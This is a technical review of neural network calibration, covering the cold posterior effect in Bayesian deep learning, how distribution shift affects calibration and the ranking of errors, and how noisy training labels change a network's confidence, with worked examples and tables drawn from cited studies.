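Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, give a simple reason why the standard posterior might be too diffuse. Suppose an image belongs to one of ten classes and, before seeing its label, we consider every set of ten class probabilities equally likely. This flat prior is a Dirichlet distribution whose ten parameters all equal 1. Observing a label adds 1 to the parameter of that class, and the expected probability of a class is its parameter divided by the sum of all ten parameters. After we observe the label, the labelled class therefore has an expected probability of 2/11,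 or about 0.18, and each of the others has 1/11.

If we count the label 1/T times, the expected probability of the labelled class is

$$\frac{1 + 1/T}{10 + 1/T}$$

| Temperature | Times the label counts | Probability of the labelled class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11/20 = 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 101/110 = 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,001/1,010 = 0.99 |

If one label in 100 is wrong, a predicted probability of 0.99 is about right and 0.18 is too low. If 45 in 100 are wrong, 0.55 is right and the lower temperatures make the model overconfident. In regression, we can state how noisy we believe the labels are by setting the noise variance. The usual likelihood for classification has no such setting, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that the temperature serves as a substitute.

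A real network is less diffuse than this because it shares evidence between inputs. If 50 similar images all have the label "cat" and must have the same class probabilities, the probability of "cat" is 51/60, or 0.85, without any sharpening. The usual prior on weights also isn't flat over the class probabilities. When Wenzel and colleagues drew networks at random from their prior, each network gave most of its probability to the same few classes for all the CIFAR-10 training images. The ten-class example shows how a standard posterior can be too diffuse, but we need experiments to find out whether this happens in networks.

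### Checking the sampler

Wenzel and colleagues found evidence that poor sampling of the standard posterior (T = 1) does not fully explain why sharpened posteriors predict better. They tested their sampler on small networks with artificial data drawn from the model itself, where T = 1 has to be best. It agreed closely with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower and more accurate method, and both performed best at T = 1. They also estimated that an infinitely large collection of samples would improve the log score at T = 1 on CIFAR-10 to 0.341, which is still worse than the scores at lower temperatures.

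Izmailov and colleagues then ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full-sized networks. For CIFAR-10, three independent runs produced 720 sampled networks and together took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Some of the weights differed between runs, but the predictions were mostly similar. 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98% for IMDB passed a standard convergence check.

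At T = 1, the averaged predictions were more accurate and had a better log score than a deep ensemble of 50 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB. Many of the sampled networks were overconfident. On some test images, they alternated between giving the true label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0, but their average was well calibrated. Izmailov and colleagues also tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10 on IMDB. Accuracy and log score were best at T = 1, while colder posteriors had a slightly lower ECE.

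These results do not show that the less compute-intensive sampler caused the effect on images, because the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs also left out data augmentation. Data augmentation means showing the network randomly altered copies of each training image, such as mirror images and shifted crops. Izmailov and colleagues separated the two factors by rerunning Wenzel and colleagues' code, using the same sampler, with and without augmentation. They also tried two ways of normalising the signals inside the network.

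| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log score, T = 1 | Log score, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, batch normalisation | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Augmentation, filter response normalisation | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| No augmentation, batch normalisation | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| No augmentation, filter response normalisation | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

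Without augmentation, sharpening made every result worse, so on this task the low-compute sampler alone does not make sharpening helpful. Turning augmentation off is still a poor remedy, because the best result in the table combines augmentation with a low temperature.

Augmentation can't explain the effect on the film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues found it there without any. They reported 81% accuracy at T = 1. Izmailov and colleagues got 85.5% from the same code with its default settings, and the log score improved from 0.45 to 0.35. They note that large steps and small batches both tend to spread the output too widely in a sampler that uses little compute. The sampler's settings therefore seem the most likely cause of the text result, though nobody has isolated which setting is responsible.

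Approximation can also cause excess spread in variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. A common version fits an independent bell curve to each weight, and *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) reports that the resulting predictions can be too uncertain. Sharpening might then compensate for the approximation. But approximation can't be the only cause of the cold posterior effect. Noci and colleagues cite work by Adlam, Snoek and Smith on Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula and sharpening still improved predictions if the model overestimated the noise.

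### What augmentation does to the likelihood

Suppose there are K possible versions of each training image. The sampler picks one at random each time it uses the image, but still counts the image once. Kapoor and colleagues show that over a long run it samples from

$$p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{j=1}^{K} p\big(y_i \mid t_j(x_i), \theta\big)^{1/K}$$

where $t_j(x_i)$ is version j of image i. Each version contributes only 1/K of a label. In the ten-class example with ten versions and no shared evidence between them, the labelled class gets 1.1/10.1, or 0.11, which is barely more than the 0.10 it had before anyone saw the label. Setting T = 1/K gives each version a full label again.

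That correction would be too strong if all ten versions were identical, because they would contain no more information than one, and T = 0.1 would count the same label ten times. Crops of a photograph fall somewhere between identical and unrelated, so the best temperature should depend on how varied the versions are.

Kapoor and colleagues confirmed this with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. The log score was best at T = 1 with horizontal or vertical flips, which give two versions per image. It was best at T between 0.01 and 0.1 with crops, which give roughly 100 versions, and at T = 0.0001 or below with AugMix, which combines many kinds of distortion. This is the best evidence that augmentation is a cause, because the theory predicted the order of the results, not only an effect.

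There is also evidence that undercounting is not the whole explanation. Kapoor and colleagues report that Nabarro and colleagues built a proper likelihood by averaging the network's output over all versions of an image, and that sharpening still helped. Kapoor and colleagues respond that a proper likelihood can still describe the data badly, because people don't label a photograph by looking at all its distorted copies.

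Their own alternative keeps T at 1 and changes the prior on the class probabilities. They replace the Dirichlet parameters of 1 with a small number α, which favours confident predictions on the training images without favouring any particular class. One label then leads to a probability of

$$\frac{1 + \alpha}{1 + 10\alpha}$$

With α = 0.1 this is 0.55, the same as sharpening with T = 0.1. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, the standard likelihood needed T = 0.001 for its best accuracy. With α = 10⁻⁶, the modified model's accuracy at T = 1 was close to its best and changed little at other temperatures. So Bayesian networks don't need sharpening if the model includes the assumption that the labels are clean. Someone still has to choose α, though, and in further experiments the best value varied with the amount of label noise.

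### Labels that every annotator agreed on

In *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Aitchison attributes the effect to how people assemble benchmarks. Imagine that S annotators label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If a network gives the label y a probability of p, the probability that all S annotators choose y is

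$$p^S$$

If S annotators label an image independently, the likelihood that they all choose the same given label is the single-label likelihood raised to the power S, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/S. With three annotators, a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 gives unanimous agreement on "cat" a probability of 73%. A network that gives "cat" 0.6 gives unanimous agreement only 22%, so the agreement counts heavily against that network. The match with T = 1/S is only approximate, because the full likelihood would also include the images that the annotators disagreed about, which datasets usually leave out.

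Aitchison tested the theory on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Sharpening greatly helped a network trained on one label per image, but the benefit nearly vanished when the network was trained on all the labels. However, Aitchison acknowledges that 50 matching labels strengthen the likelihood about as much as T = 0.02 does. The result would therefore be much the same if the original likelihood were too weak for some other reason.

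Aitchison compared 12,500 galaxy photographs chosen at random with 12,500 on which volunteers had agreed most, using 2,500 of each for training. As the temperature fell, the test error and log score changed by a factor of about three on the high-agreement images and by about 20% on the random ones. Selecting for agreement mattered, but it also yields clearer images with fewer wrong labels, so the result fits the account of Kapoor and colleagues equally well.

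Noci and colleagues found evidence against this theory as an explanation of the original results. CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset SVHN are both carefully selected, yet T = 1 was close to optimal on both without augmentation. They then simulated the selection by using copies of a trained network as annotators. Selecting only the training images had no effect on the best temperature, but sharpening helped when they selected the test images in the same way. Part of the benefit of sharpening may therefore come from test sets that leave out ambiguous images, on which less confident predictions would score better.

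### Poor priors and small datasets

The prior has the most influence when there are few training examples. To test whether the prior was the reason sharpening helps, Noci and colleagues trained networks without augmentation on random subsets of SVHN, from 32,768 images down to 4,096. Sharpening helped more as the subsets got smaller. Agreement among annotators can't explain this trend, since a random subset has the same share of clear images as the full set.

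The same trend appeared with a small network on two overlapping clusters of points, where the ideal boundary between the classes is a straight line. With 32 points, the standard posterior gave a more complicated boundary than the posterior at T = 0.01. This suggests the usual prior gives too much weight to complicated functions, at least in this example.

The prior's width probably doesn't fully explain why sharpening helps. Wenzel and colleagues and Kapoor and colleagues each tried a range of prior variances, but neither group found one that made T = 1 perform as well as a lower temperature. Both groups used data augmentation, however. Izmailov and colleagues trained without it, and every prior variance they tried gave better results than ordinary training. The prior therefore seems to matter less than augmentation for the original image result, and to matter more when data are scarce. Kapoor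 and colleagues suggest that very small datasets leave the posterior too wide in some directions, the same problem that harms Bayesian networks on corrupted images.

Later research has not traced the effect to a single cause. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that the effect depends on the network's architecture and, for some models, persists without data augmentation. *Priors Matter* (2025) found it in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. On simplified Atari games, with 50 runs at each of five temperatures, lower temperatures were clearly associated with higher scores. Agreement among annotators can't explain this result, because the program learns from its own experience rather than from human labels. The program also starts with very little data, which is when a poor prior does the most harm.

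### Underfitting as a common symptom

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the cold posterior effect implies underfitting, which means that the model fits the training data less closely than would be best for prediction. Part of the reason is a short calculation. If we raise the likelihood to a power w, the average log-likelihood of the training data under the posterior changes at the rate

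$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w\left[\ln p(D \mid \theta)\right] = \mathrm{Var}_w\left[\ln p(D \mid \theta)\right] \ge 0$$

Sharpening the likelihood never worsens the average fit to the training data, because the fit changes at a rate equal to a variance, which is never negative. If sharpening also improves predictions on new data, the standard posterior was fitting the training data too loosely.

This result shows that the standard posterior in these cases underfits its training data rather than overfitting it, but not why. A likelihood weakened by augmentation causes underfitting, and a prior that conflicts with the data can too.

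### When to sharpen and when to flatten

Statisticians who study misspecified models usually recommend flattening the posterior with a power below one, as Grünwald and van Ommen did for their polynomials. Sharpening is right when each example carries more information than the likelihood implies, and flattening is right when it carries less, because the data are noisier than the model assumes or the examples partly repeat each other. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the right power was above one when the assumed noise was too high and below one when it was too low.

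Benchmark images have unusually clean labels, and augmentation weakens the likelihood further. Both make sharpening more useful. Aitchison added wrong labels to CIFAR-10 while keeping the network and sampler the same. As the share of wrong labels grew, the advantage of low temperatures shrank and then reversed.

The prior may also contribute. Noci and colleagues suspect that the prior in Grünwald and van Ommen's example favoured simple curves, so giving it more weight helped, but that the usual prior for neural networks favours functions that are too complicated. They have tested only the part about networks, on small examples.

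Aitchison advises caution when a network needs a very low temperature, because this may point to a fault in the prior or the sampler that researchers should fix directly. A single power can also combine the effects of several faults. Suppose a hospital's dataset contains ten near-identical X-rays of each patient, which calls for a power of 1/10, and five radiologists agreed on every label, which calls for a power of 5. The combined power is 1/2. A search for the best score on held-out patients might well find that value, but it would not show that the labels were stronger evidence than the model assumed and that the images were weaker evidence.

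## What does distribution shift do to calibration and to the ranking of errors?

Distribution shift often makes a network overconfident, because its accuracy falls faster than its confidence. It can also weaken the ranking of errors, meaning the tendency of right answers to have higher confidence than wrong ones. Poor ranking is harder to fix than poor calibration. With labelled examples of the new data, an engineer can often restore calibration by fitting a single temperature. But with two classes, a temperature never changes the order of answers by confidence, and with more classes it reorders only some of them.

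Suppose two networks are each right on 72% of shifted images. The first gives every answer a confidence of 70%. The second gives half its answers a confidence of 90% and is right on 92% of them, and gives the other half a confidence of 50% and is right on 52% of them. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2%. A person with time to check half of each network's answers will find half of the first network's errors, but can find 86% of the second's by checking the less confident half.

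A shift can also break calibration without harming a ranking. Suppose a pneumonia classifier is calibrated in a hospital where half the patients have pneumonia, then used in a clinic where only one in ten does. If the disease looks the same in both places, the classifier separates sick from healthy patients as well as before, but only about 31% of the clinic patients it gives an 80% probability have pneumonia. The area under the ROC curve would not reveal this problem because, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, it does not measure calibration.

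### Corrections that stop working

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) provided the historical baseline in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained networks on clean data and tested them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. They also tested a network that predicts ad clicks, shifting its inputs by replacing some categories with random ones. The table gives the median ECE over the shifted datasets, with the upper quartile in brackets.

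| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% (28.8%) | 10.2% (16.4%) | 9.7% (13.5%) |
| Temperature scaling on clean data | 4.9% (18.0%) | 7.2% (12.9%) | 11.3% (14.9%) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% (17.4%) | 4.3% (10.9%) | 8.5% (11.6%) |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% (11.0%) | 3.2% (5.3%) | 10.0% (14.1%) |

Calibration got worse with every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling fitted on clean data still helped with images, but it left large calibration errors under strong distortion. On the advertising data, it made calibration worse than no correction did.

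Ovadia and colleagues partly measured the ranking of errors by plotting accuracy among the answers above each confidence threshold. On the distorted images, ensembles and dropout were more accurate at high confidence than the other methods. In a harder test, networks trained to recognise 10 classes of bacteria from their DNA were also tested on 60 classes they had never seen. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with at least 90% confidence were right. The researchers also split the advertising network's Brier score into its parts. Most of the deterioration came from reliability, but the ensemble lost resolution faster than any other method.

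### When underconfidence meets falling accuracy

Some newer image models are underconfident on familiar data, which changes how shift affects their ECE. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs with ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, which date from 2022 and 2023. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the three newer models were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1% respectively.

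They then used 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet, covering 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. All six models became less accurate as the corruption grew stronger, while ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones. The same happened on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected with the original procedure, where ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for the older models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones.

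A falling ECE is not necessarily an improvement, as an invented example shows. A two-class network gives the same confidence to every image at a given level of corruption, and its confidence falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point of accuracy it loses. The last two columns show the results after temperature scaling calibrates the network on clean images, with a temperature of 0.67.

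| Images | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score of the confidence | Corrected confidence | Corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 77% | 9% | 0.13 | 86% | 0% |
| Mild corruption | 72% | 70% | 2% | 0.20 | 78% | 6% |
| Moderate corruption | 68% | 68% | 0% | 0.22 | 76% | 8% |
| Severe corruption | 60% | 64% | 4% | 0.24 | 70% | 10% |

The network is underconfident on clean images, so mild corruption lowers its ECE from 9% to 2% even though it doubles the number of errors. The ECE reaches zero where accuracy has fallen to match the confidence, and beyond that point the network is overconfident. The Brier score, which here compares the stated confidence with whether the answer was right, gets worse with each increase in corruption. Correcting the network's confidence on clean images removes the underconfidence that would have offset the loss of accuracy, so the corrected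 network is overconfident at every level of corruption.

Hekler and colleagues found this kind of backfiring in real models. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points compared with no correction. For ConvNeXt, correction helped on ImageNet-V2 but did harm on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because an older network misclassifies them. Even so, the corrected newer models had a lower ECE than the corrected older ones under severe shift, so backfiring is not a reason to prefer an older model.

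After further training on pictures of skin lesions, all four designs that Hekler and colleagues tested, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, had an ECE that rose instead of falling when corruption caused more errors. They therefore suspect that the falling ECE on ImageNet comes from extensive earlier training on similar photographs and not from the architecture, though they did not test the causes separately. They reported the ECE, Brier score and log score but did not measure how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, so we can't tell whether the models with a falling ECE still gave lower confidence to their wrong answers.

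### A low error on very few answers

ECE can also fall because a model stops producing answers. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two models from a search-and-rescue robot, first on simulated images of a disaster arena and then on photographs of a physical copy of it. The ECE of one, a segmentation model that labels each pixel, fell from 44.8% in simulation to 3.5% on the photographs, and its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5%.

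But this model leaves a pixel blank if its confidence is too low, and both figures exclude blank pixels. It labelled 6.0% of the pixels in simulation and only 1.0% in the photographs. A robot relying on it would have had almost no information about the terrain, despite the excellent scores.

Fitting the temperature on simulated images made calibration on the photographs much worse. The model was badly overconfident on the simulated images, so the best temperature for them was about 19. On the photographs, where 98.5% of the remaining labels were correct, the same temperature raised the ECE from 3.5% to 64.2%, which implies an average confidence of only about 34%.

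The robot's other model assigns a class to every patch of terrain. Its ECE was 38.5% in simulation and 40.3% on the photographs. Temperature scaling, fitted in simulation, reduced the ECE on the photographs to 6.7%. The correction presumably worked because the model was overconfident by about the same amount in both settings. Both results come from a single arena, with 52 simulated and 72 real test images. Argüello Ron and colleagues did not measure the ranking of errors for either model.

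### Predicting which way confidence will be wrong

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives a formula for the direction and size of the error in a simple case. Graph neural networks make predictions about linked items, called nodes, such as accounts in a social network. In Bahi's model there are two classes of node. The network averages the features of each node's neighbours and feeds the result to a linear classifier, which an engineer has calibrated on the original graph. For a node with score t on a new graph,

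$$\text{stated confidence} = \sigma(t) \qquad \text{actual accuracy} = \sigma(\kappa t)$$

This matches Berta and colleagues' two-class model, where κ would be the classifier's expertise divided by its confidence level. A κ below 1 means overconfidence, a κ above 1 means underconfidence, and a temperature of 1/κ corrects either. When the links change between the two graphs, the formula for κ is

$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t - 1)\,\left(1 + 4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\right)}{(2h_s - 1)\,\left(1 + 4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\right)}$$

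Here $h_s$ is the share of links in the original graph that join nodes of the same class, and $h_t$ is the corresponding share in the new graph. The number ρ measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise in the features.

Suppose ρ is 1 and 80% of the original links join nodes of the same class. If the share falls to 60% in the new graph, κ is 0.28, and only about 65% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. If the share rises to 90%, κ is 1.61, and about 97% of such answers are right. A shift that makes the task easier can therefore cause underconfidence too. Extra noise in the features always pushes κ below 1.

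As $h_t$ approaches 50%, neighbours become equally likely to belong to either class, and κ approaches zero. The correct temperature then grows without limit and moves every prediction to 50%. These predictions are perfectly calibrated but carry no information about the class, because the averaged features no longer distinguish the classes.

Bahi also added noise to the features of five real graphs. A temperature fitted on labelled nodes from the noisy data lowered the ECE to 2.4% or less on every graph. Compared with no correction, a temperature fitted on the original data lowered the ECE on four graphs but raised it from 14.5% to 20.6% on the fifth. Labels from the new data are often unavailable, so Bahi tried to set the temperature from an estimate of the network's accuracy that needs no labels. This raised the ECE on all five graphs, compared with no correction. On one of them, the estimated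 accuracy was 81% and the true accuracy was 38%.

Bahi measured the ranking of errors on artificial graphs where a random half of the nodes had strong added noise. Using a single temperature for all nodes did not change the area under the ROC curve for detecting errors. A separate temperature for each node could have improved it by lowering confidence on the noisy nodes, but made only a marginal difference.

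### Preparing for a shift without seeing it

Without labels from the new data, an engineer can try to make the network's confidence more robust in advance. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks to find out which methods work under real shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides with a different stain.

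Without correction after training, the best training method combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards the network for spreading out its predictions. Among models trained from scratch, it had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and neither technique was as consistent alone. Among corrected models, no special training method consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

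The best correction for a single network used images unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten held-out examples, gave each texture equal probability across all classes, and fitted a temperature to the combined set. Under shift, this worked at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for the purpose, even on medical images that look nothing like the textures.

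The method probably works because confident answers score badly on the texture images, so the best temperature for the mixture is higher than for the familiar images alone. The higher temperature makes every prediction more diffuse, including those on familiar images, which would explain why the method sometimes gave a substantially higher ECE on familiar data.

Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of data, improved calibration under shift regardless of the correction method. Averaging the predictions of three networks also helped. For these ensembles, temperature scaling worked best when applied to each network before averaging, and the texture images often made calibration worse. Averaging already makes the predictions more diffuse, so the texture images may make them too diffuse.

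These results are a better guide to practice than tests on artificial corruptions, because the shifts are real and the tasks are varied. But Roschewitz and colleagues report only ECE, which measures only calibration, and the Brier score, which mixes calibration with informativeness. Neither shows whether any method made wrong answers easier to find.

### Whether confidence still finds the mistakes

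In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured both calibration and the ranking of errors on satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Then they added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

Average ECE was below 4% on clean images. Under medium-severity cloud, it rose to 40.0% for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and to 24.1% for encoders trained on everyday photographs. Temperature scaling on clean images did not reduce these errors, which became 40.3% and 25.1%. The encoders' calibration rankings on clean images and under cloud were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

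Replacing the simple classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud, but tripled it on clean images. As with the texture images, the method reduced overconfidence under shift but worsened calibration on familiar data.

Lehmann and colleagues first measured ranking by how much accuracy improved when the classifier skipped the 10% of images on which it was least confident. Under the most severe corruption, the improvement fell to about zero. This is weak evidence that the ranking was completely lost, because even a perfect ranking would have improved accuracy only slightly. Under the heaviest cloud, where 15% of answers were right, it would have raised accuracy to 16.7%.

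Their second measure, the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, needs no fixed cut-off. Answers are sorted by confidence, and the error rate is computed among the most confident 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. The average of these rates is the area under the curve. Subtracting the area for a perfect ordering gives the excess area, which is zero if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

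The excess area also depends on accuracy, so we need to know what a useless ranking would score. With accuracy a, a random ordering has an average error rate of $1-a$ and a perfect ordering has $1 - a + a\ln a$, so

$$\text{excess area of a random ordering} = -a \ln a$$

The table compares this with the measured values. The last column shows the confidence ranking's improvement over a random ordering, as a percentage of the improvement a perfect ordering would give. These percentages are rough because they use accuracies averaged over all encoders and four datasets.

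| Images | Accuracy | Measured excess area | Excess area of a random ordering | Progress towards a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.15 | 74% |
| Medium cloud | 34% | 0.187 | 0.37 | 49% |
| Heaviest cloud | 15% | 0.201 | 0.28 | 29% |

The ranking therefore got much worse as the cloud thickened, but it did not become random. Recalibrating on cloudy images could lower average confidence to match accuracy, but it would not restore most of the lost ranking quality.

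Lehmann and colleagues suggest that some encoders stay confident because their features barely respond to the corruption, which leaves the classifier with almost the same input as before. Encoders trained on satellite or aerial images had more rigid features, and they also produced more than twice as many confident errors on images whose features had moved unusually far. This evidence is only correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, had rigid features but was the least overconfident of all.

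Calibration and informativeness can also fail together when the task is to detect a rare event. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) tested a fraud detector in ten settings, five of them on other datasets. It measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for separating fraud from legitimate cases, rather than correct predictions from errors. The ECE was 9% or less in every setting with an AUROC of at least 0.94, and between 18% and 37% in every setting with an AUROC below 0.88. In the worst setting, the observed frequency of fraud stayed near the base rate regardless of the predicted probability.

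Measuring only the ranking would also be a mistake. The usual risk–coverage curve counts each answer as right or wrong, so it stays the same if the confidences change but their order doesn't. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) evaluated models that find shadows in overhead images of new locations, and the failure at those locations looked 2.3 times as large when the log score replaced the right-or-wrong errors.

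Even a good ranking score may come from differences between groups of images instead of differences within them. Suppose a network gives 90% confidence to every clear image, of which 95% are right, and 60% to every foggy image, of which 50% are right. With equal numbers of each, the area under the ROC curve for detecting errors is 0.78. Within either group it is 0.5, because every image gets the same confidence, so on a day of constant fog the confidence score could not separate a camera's errors from its correct answers. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out that corruption benchmarks pool a fixed mix of corruptions that a camera in use will not encounter.

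## How do wrong training labels change a network's confidence?

Wrong training labels can make a network underconfident or overconfident. If the network learns how often each label occurs for a given kind of input, it becomes underconfident, because the wrong labels make the right answer look less frequent than it is. If it instead memorises the label of every training example, it becomes overconfident, because it fits the wrong labels with the same certainty as the right ones.

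### What a perfect learner would predict

Suppose there are K classes, and annotators switch a fraction e of the labels at random, spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. If a class has a true probability of p for some input, its share of the recorded labels is

$$\text{noisy probability} = (1-e)\,p + \frac{e\,(1-p)}{K-1}$$

The first term counts the labels of this class that stay correct, and the second counts the labels that mistakes move into it from other classes. A network with unlimited data gets its best log score by stating these noisy probabilities. With ten classes:

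| True probability | e = 0.1 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Evenly spread label noise pulls every probability towards 1/K. As long as e is below (K − 1)/K, or 90% with ten classes, it doesn't change which class ranks first or how inputs rank by confidence. The predictions are therefore underconfident but still informative, and anyone who knows e can recover the true probabilities by solving the formula for p.

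When more than 90% of labels are wrong, the formula gives the true class a lower probability than each of the other classes. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a small network on MNIST digits with a wrong label on every image. In this case, the formula gives the true class a probability of zero and each other class 1/9. Test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the network had in effect learned which answer to avoid, so its predictions still contained information about the true class.

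Annotators make some mistakes more often than others, and this uneven noise can change which class a network predicts. Suppose they label 40% of cats as dogs but never label a dog as a cat. An image that is a cat with probability 60% then gets the label "cat" only 36% of the time, so a network that learns the noisy labels perfectly predicts "dog". Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* that such a network is miscalibrated against the true labels. They also analyse forward correction, which converts the network's predictions into probabilities for the noisy labels before comparing them with the recorded labels. With the right error rates and unlimited data, forward correction gives perfect calibration.

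### Fitting the wrong labels too

Real training sets are finite and usually have one label per example, and a large network can memorise these labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Their networks fitted between 99% and 100% of these labels, while accuracy on test images stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95% of more than a million random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the amount of noise.

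Memorised wrong labels also affect predictions on new inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labelled 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10 as cats and trained a network until it fitted every label. The network then classified about 30% of new dogs as cats. A perfect learner would have given each new dog a 30% probability of being labelled "cat" and predicted "dog" every time.

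Feng and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which the network memorises one noisy label for every possible input. Its confidence is 100% everywhere, so its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its error rate. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the true answers are certain, the two kinds of learner compare as follows:

| Learner | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect learner of noisy labels | 100% | 80% | 20% |
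| Memorising network | 80% | 100% | 20% |

The perfect learner and the memorising network have the same ECE, but only the perfect learner is easy to fix, by raising its confidence to 100%. Lowering the memorising network's confidence to 80% brings its ECE to zero, but its right and wrong answers still have the same confidence, so users can't tell them apart by confidence.

Training several networks on the same data can reveal unjustified confidence. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, each from a different starting point. As training went on, the networks became more confident about unseen images but disagreed more with each other. Their predicted labels for any given unseen image were spread evenly over the classes. Averaging the predictions of many such networks should therefore give each class a probability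 close to 10%, which is correct for a random label. This case is extreme, however, because the labels contained no real pattern for the networks to agree on.

### Training time, size and regularisation

Networks often learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions such as wrong labels, so it matters a lot when training stops. Baygorrea and Gomes trained networks on MNIST with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong. They tried stopping when a measure of the predictions peaked. This measure is zero both for uniform predictions and for completely certain ones. On average, test accuracy was 16.3 percentage points higher than with the better of two simple rules, which were to train for all 200 passes through the data or to stop when the training loss levelled off.

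In the early phase, a network behaves somewhat like the perfect learner. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022) found in *ProSelfLC* that before networks fit severe noise, their confidence is far below their accuracy, and more noise widens the gap. If training then continues until the network is overconfident, average confidence must match accuracy at some point. A low ECE at that point would be little evidence that the network had learned the right probabilities.

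Networks don't always learn clean patterns before they memorise wrong labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning arithmetic, trained on the whole dataset at every update, memorised wrong labels faster than they fitted the right ones. A similar pattern appeared on MNIST under the same kind of training. Early stopping may therefore fail to prevent memorisation in such cases.

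Larger networks can memorise more without necessarily becoming less accurate. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, 1,400 of which showed cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small or shallow networks became less accurate on new images of cats and dogs as they memorised the cars. Large, deep networks reached their best accuracy after fitting all the random labels. The pattern was similar when the randomly labelled images showed cats and dogs instead of cars.

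Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solved a simpler model exactly. One part learns the shared rule and another provides the capacity to fit individual labels. The balance between the two determines whether test accuracy is best before the model has fitted every label or only once it has. They measured accuracy but not calibration, so a large network that is accurate after memorising the noise might still be overconfident.

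Regularisation can slow memorisation, but its effect varies. Zhang and colleagues found that weight decay prevented one CIFAR-10 network from fitting random labels, but others still fitted them perfectly. On ImageNet, a network trained with regularisation fitted about 90% of the random labels.

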